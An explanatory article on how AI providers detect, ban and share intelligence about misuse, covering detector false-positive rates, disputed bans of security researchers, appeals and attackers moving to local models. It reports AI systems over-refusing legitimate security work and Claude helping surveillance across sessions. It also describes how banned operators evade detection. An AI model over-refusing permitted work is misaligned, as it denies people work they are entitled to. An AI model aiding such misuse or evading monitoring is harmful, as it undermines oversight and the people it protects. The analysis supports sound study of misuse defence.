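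A provider can ban accounts on its own, but it may need help to stop the rest of an operation. In the case of the Chinese dating-app studio, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their store reviews. It also alerted other AI companies, because the studio used their models to suggest replies and make profile pictures. Deciding when to ban accounts can also be hard. An early ban may warn the rest of a group. Waiting lets investigators find more accounts, but the harm continues in the meantime.

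### Patterns that one message hides

A request for 50 tweets about electricity prices could come from a campaign volunteer. It looks more suspicious when the same user keeps asking for batches of 50 and wants each batch to pass as the opinions of many people.

Anthropic found that one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A program asked Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. A reader would have to know Bangladeshi politics to see that any one story was false, but anyone comparing the accounts could see that they all produced this same unusual set of content.

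Providers have also published tools for finding patterns without having staff read conversations one by one. Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, uses Claude to summarise conversations without identifying details, groups similar ones, and gives each group a title and description. In one search it found a network of automated accounts writing spam to push websites up in search results, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Clio leaves out very small groups because they could identify someone, so an attacker who works alone in an unusual way may not appear in the results.

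OpenAI has used automatic classifiers to study what people do with ChatGPT. It has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to detect scams three times as often as to create them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT*. That estimate depends on recognising scammers, and if one asks ChatGPT to translate a friendly message to a victim, OpenAI may count the request as translation rather than as part of a scam.

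### What investigators can't look back at

Zero data retention removes the conversations that investigators would compare. The provider still has payment details and can see the number and timing of requests. Under such an arrangement, Anthropic might have noticed regular bursts of activity from the Kenyan user but not the 50 tweets. It also couldn't have tested a new detector on the user's old conversations.

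Ordinary privacy rules have the same effect to a lesser degree. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and a tip arrives on day 40, investigators can see only what the user has done since day 10.

Keeping all user messages for longer would help investigators, but it would also expose more innocent people's data. A reseller's account may contain the messages of a dozen unrelated customers. When Anthropic investigated Chinese AI companies that had fed their users' conversations into Claude, it found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Most of them probably didn't know their messages had reached Claude.

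### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

A detector can be very accurate and still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious accounts and only 0.5% of the innocent ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | about 5,000 |

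Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged accounts are malicious, or about 2%. If the provider banned them all automatically, it would lose about 53 innocent customers for every malicious one. Innocent accounts are so much more common that even a tiny share of them outnumbers the attackers. To make half of the flagged accounts malicious, the provider would have to cut its false alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.01% without missing any more attackers.

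A second check can help. Suppose it also flags 90% of the malicious accounts that the first check flagged and 2% of the innocent ones. That leaves about 86 malicious accounts and 100 innocent ones, which is nearly an even split. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A classifier might flag a security researcher for studying malware, and the other check might flag the same researcher for using a VPN.

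People therefore have to review flagged accounts before the provider bans anyone. At ten minutes per account, reviewing 5,095 accounts would take about 850 hours. If the reviewers recognised every malicious account and wrongly banned only 1% of the innocent ones, they would ban 95 malicious users and 50 innocent ones, so about a third of the bans would be mistakes.

### A disputed ban

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j. About two days earlier, log4j had posted about taking full control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* reports that OpenAI's email listed "Cyber Abuse" as the only type of violation and included an appeal button.

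log4j denied having used OpenAI's models to find or exploit flaws. By their account, they had only reverse-engineered software on their own computer, which means taking a finished program apart to see how it works. As of 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity it had flagged, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. The timing points to the television, but CafeF notes that log4j's post about the ban didn't mention it.

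OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni said users shouldn't lose their accounts simply for reverse-engineering devices. He called the restrictions largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. His statement makes log4j's story more believable but doesn't establish what happened, because OpenAI may have seen something in the user's account that log4j left out.

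A detector could easily confuse legitimate security research with misuse. The China-linked group that told Gemini to act as a security auditor was also studying the built-in software of consumer devices. Someone examining their own television may ask many of the same questions, and the provider can't tell who owns it.

### What an appeal can correct

An appeal lets the user supply evidence the detector lacked, such as a contract for a security test or proof that they own a device. Users have to log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, according to Kiến Thức. The site also warns that opening a new account to get around a ban may break the rules and hurt an appeal.

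Users report very different results from appeals. CafeF mentions one person who said OpenAI rejected their appeal in less than an hour with a standard letter, and another who said they appealed several times and got their account back after about 20 minutes. In *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer blames a ban on a fault in OpenAI's software and complains that "AI-assisted support" rejected the appeal without giving a reason. Nobody has verified these stories, and people satisfied with their appeals have less reason to write about them.

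If the provider handles an appeal by repeating the original check, it will probably make the same mistake again. It also shouldn't give in just because a user keeps asking, since malicious users can be persistent too. Detailed explanations of the decision would help honest users respond, but they would also show attackers what to change.

OpenAI hasn't published figures on bans like log4j's, according to CafeF. The numbers of bans, appeals and reversals would be more informative than individual complaints, though a low reversal rate could mean either that OpenAI makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them.

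### Approval in advance

Trusted access programmes can spare security researchers some of these mistakes. Verified defenders in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or reverse-engineer software.

CafeF reports that the Red tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in security. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Applying doesn't guarantee access, and CafeF couldn't establish whether the log4j project had applied to either programme.

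OpenAI announced a special access programme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. It said it would consider applicants' safety oversight, intended use and security. Approved customers could get some biological content that OpenAI blocks for others, but not help with weaponising biological agents. Anthropic has equivalent verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Providers still need to monitor accounts after approving them, because verified users can lend their accounts or have them stolen. Anthropic wants to make access to advanced biology depend on evidence about the account and the institution, and on basic data retention. With stored records, a provider could see that someone had suddenly started using a vaccine researcher's account to ask about something else.

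These programmes can easily favour large institutions. A university or security company has a public address, a legal department and managers who can vouch for an employee. An independent researcher may have none of these, and may not want to reveal their name. Yet independent researchers also find flaws that manufacturers need to fix.

A provider has reason to ask for an institution's support, since the institution can supervise the work and the provider can hold it responsible. But that support doesn't prove the purpose is harmless. Anthropic says the researcher who used Claude to study bird flu worked in a "credible institutional context". A provider could also accept other evidence from individuals, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws, although its staff would probably have to check more of it by hand.

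### Coming back after a ban

A ban works only if the provider can recognise the banned user when they return. The virologists' platform regained access to Claude within days, and Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic expects the fake-news producer in Bangladesh to try again.

Anthropic therefore builds detectors around how people work as well as which accounts they use. Changing the software and habits behind an operation usually takes longer than getting a new email address, which a banned user can do in minutes. But a user who learns what gave them away may be able to evade the detector, as the Bangladeshi operator could by asking for 14 headlines instead of 15.

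A banned user can also move to another provider, where they start with a clean record unless the companies share information. OpenAI disabled the accounts of the Russian-speaking malware developers and gave other companies indicators, traces such as web addresses and file names that help them recognise the same operation. The tip that led Anthropic to Kenya shows that such sharing can work.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If a company wrongly bans a security researcher and passes on their details, other companies may become suspicious of the researcher too. Sharing the evidence along with the conclusion reduces this risk because each company can judge the case itself, but it also exposes more of the user's data.

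### How far to trust the companies' reports

The companies that investigate misuse also write most of the public reports about it. They choose which cases to publish and rarely say how many they left out. Even the study of 832 banned accounts didn't cover all of Anthropic's bans.

Companies also can't see what happens to a project once it leaves their platform. OpenAI banned a user who was designing a tool to search social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Engadget reports that OpenAI couldn't independently verify whether any Chinese government body had used the tool.

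Providers' judgements about their own products deserve extra caution. When OpenAI says that its models gave the Russian-speaking developers no new abilities, it has a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders can't see most of its evidence. Admissions of failure are easier to believe because they are embarrassing. For instance, Anthropic says that Claude helped with Chinese surveillance across many sessions without any intervention.

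Anthropic also publishes indicators, such as web addresses, for many of its cases. A company can search its own records for those addresses, and a journalist can look up the fake news sites named in a report. A match is evidence that the operation existed, but it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

Reports from several companies about the same group are stronger evidence than a report from one. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both found links to the Russian organisation Politology. However, the companies exchange tips, so two reports may partly rest on the same information.

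Earlier evidence supports Anthropic's case against the surveillance company S2T. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, political views and social group. It traced the work to S2T, or someone acting for it. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a very similar S2T product in February 2023, based on a brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military. The brochure can't have been based on Anthropic's investigation, but it may have influenced how Anthropic interpreted the account.

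### The hotel attacks

The best outside evidence concerns GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published about six weeks before Anthropic's account, described attacks since May on the sign-in pages of hotels and similar businesses. Microsoft attributed them to part of Midnight Blizzard, which Anthropic also points to.

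Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts also describe the same phishing technique. Microsoft says the same attackers had been running AI-assisted phishing against Microsoft 365 users since February, tricking them into approving the attackers' login on a genuine Microsoft page, according to iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch*. The names of the two main malicious programs in Microsoft's account don't appear in Anthropic's list, but security companies often give the same program different names.

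In a third investigation, the security company ReliaQuest found hijacked sign-in systems, mostly at hotels, in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. It thought the methods resembled those of APT28, a separate group linked to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft acknowledged some overlap with APT28's methods but did not change its attribution.

Together, these reports leave little doubt that the hotel attacks happened and make a Russian state group the likely culprit. They are less useful for judging Claude's role, because the detailed account of what the attackers asked Claude to do comes from Anthropic, while Microsoft could study the malware and the attacks on its customers. The two companies' findings may also not be fully independent, since Anthropic says it shared intelligence with industry partners.

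An outside auditor could test Anthropic's claims more directly by reading a random sample of its cases, including some it chose not to publish.

### Attackers who run their own models

Provider reports may become less complete as attackers switch to running models on their own computers, where AI companies can't see what they do. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called OpenAI's reporting a "brief window" into misuse. He wrote that earlier models hadn't been good enough for threat actors to use, and predicted that these actors would run their models locally the following year.

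He was too early, at least for many of them. In 2026, Russian spies, extortionists and the builders of guided rockets were still using Claude. But some had already moved part of their work to where Anthropic couldn't monitor it. Mali's surveillance system, Lakana 360, ran local models on local computers, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban didn't affect the finished product. The rocket builders in Yemen had made a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

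In both cases, people used a commercial model to build something they could then run without it. A provider may therefore be able to detect an operation during development, even if it can't see how people use the result. Providers will have fewer chances to do this as downloadable models get better at programming.

Honest researchers are also moving to other models. IBTimes UK reports that Matt Brown, a security consultant, said overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He has used GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. When researchers leave because of mistaken blocks, the provider also stops getting examples from them that could help it recognize legitimate security work.

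Running a capable model locally takes suitable hardware and some technical knowledge, so skilled attackers will probably find it easiest to leave commercial services. Those who remain may be less skilled or less careful. Readers of provider reports could then wrongly conclude that attackers are becoming less capable, when the best ones have only switched to local models, which providers can't monitor.
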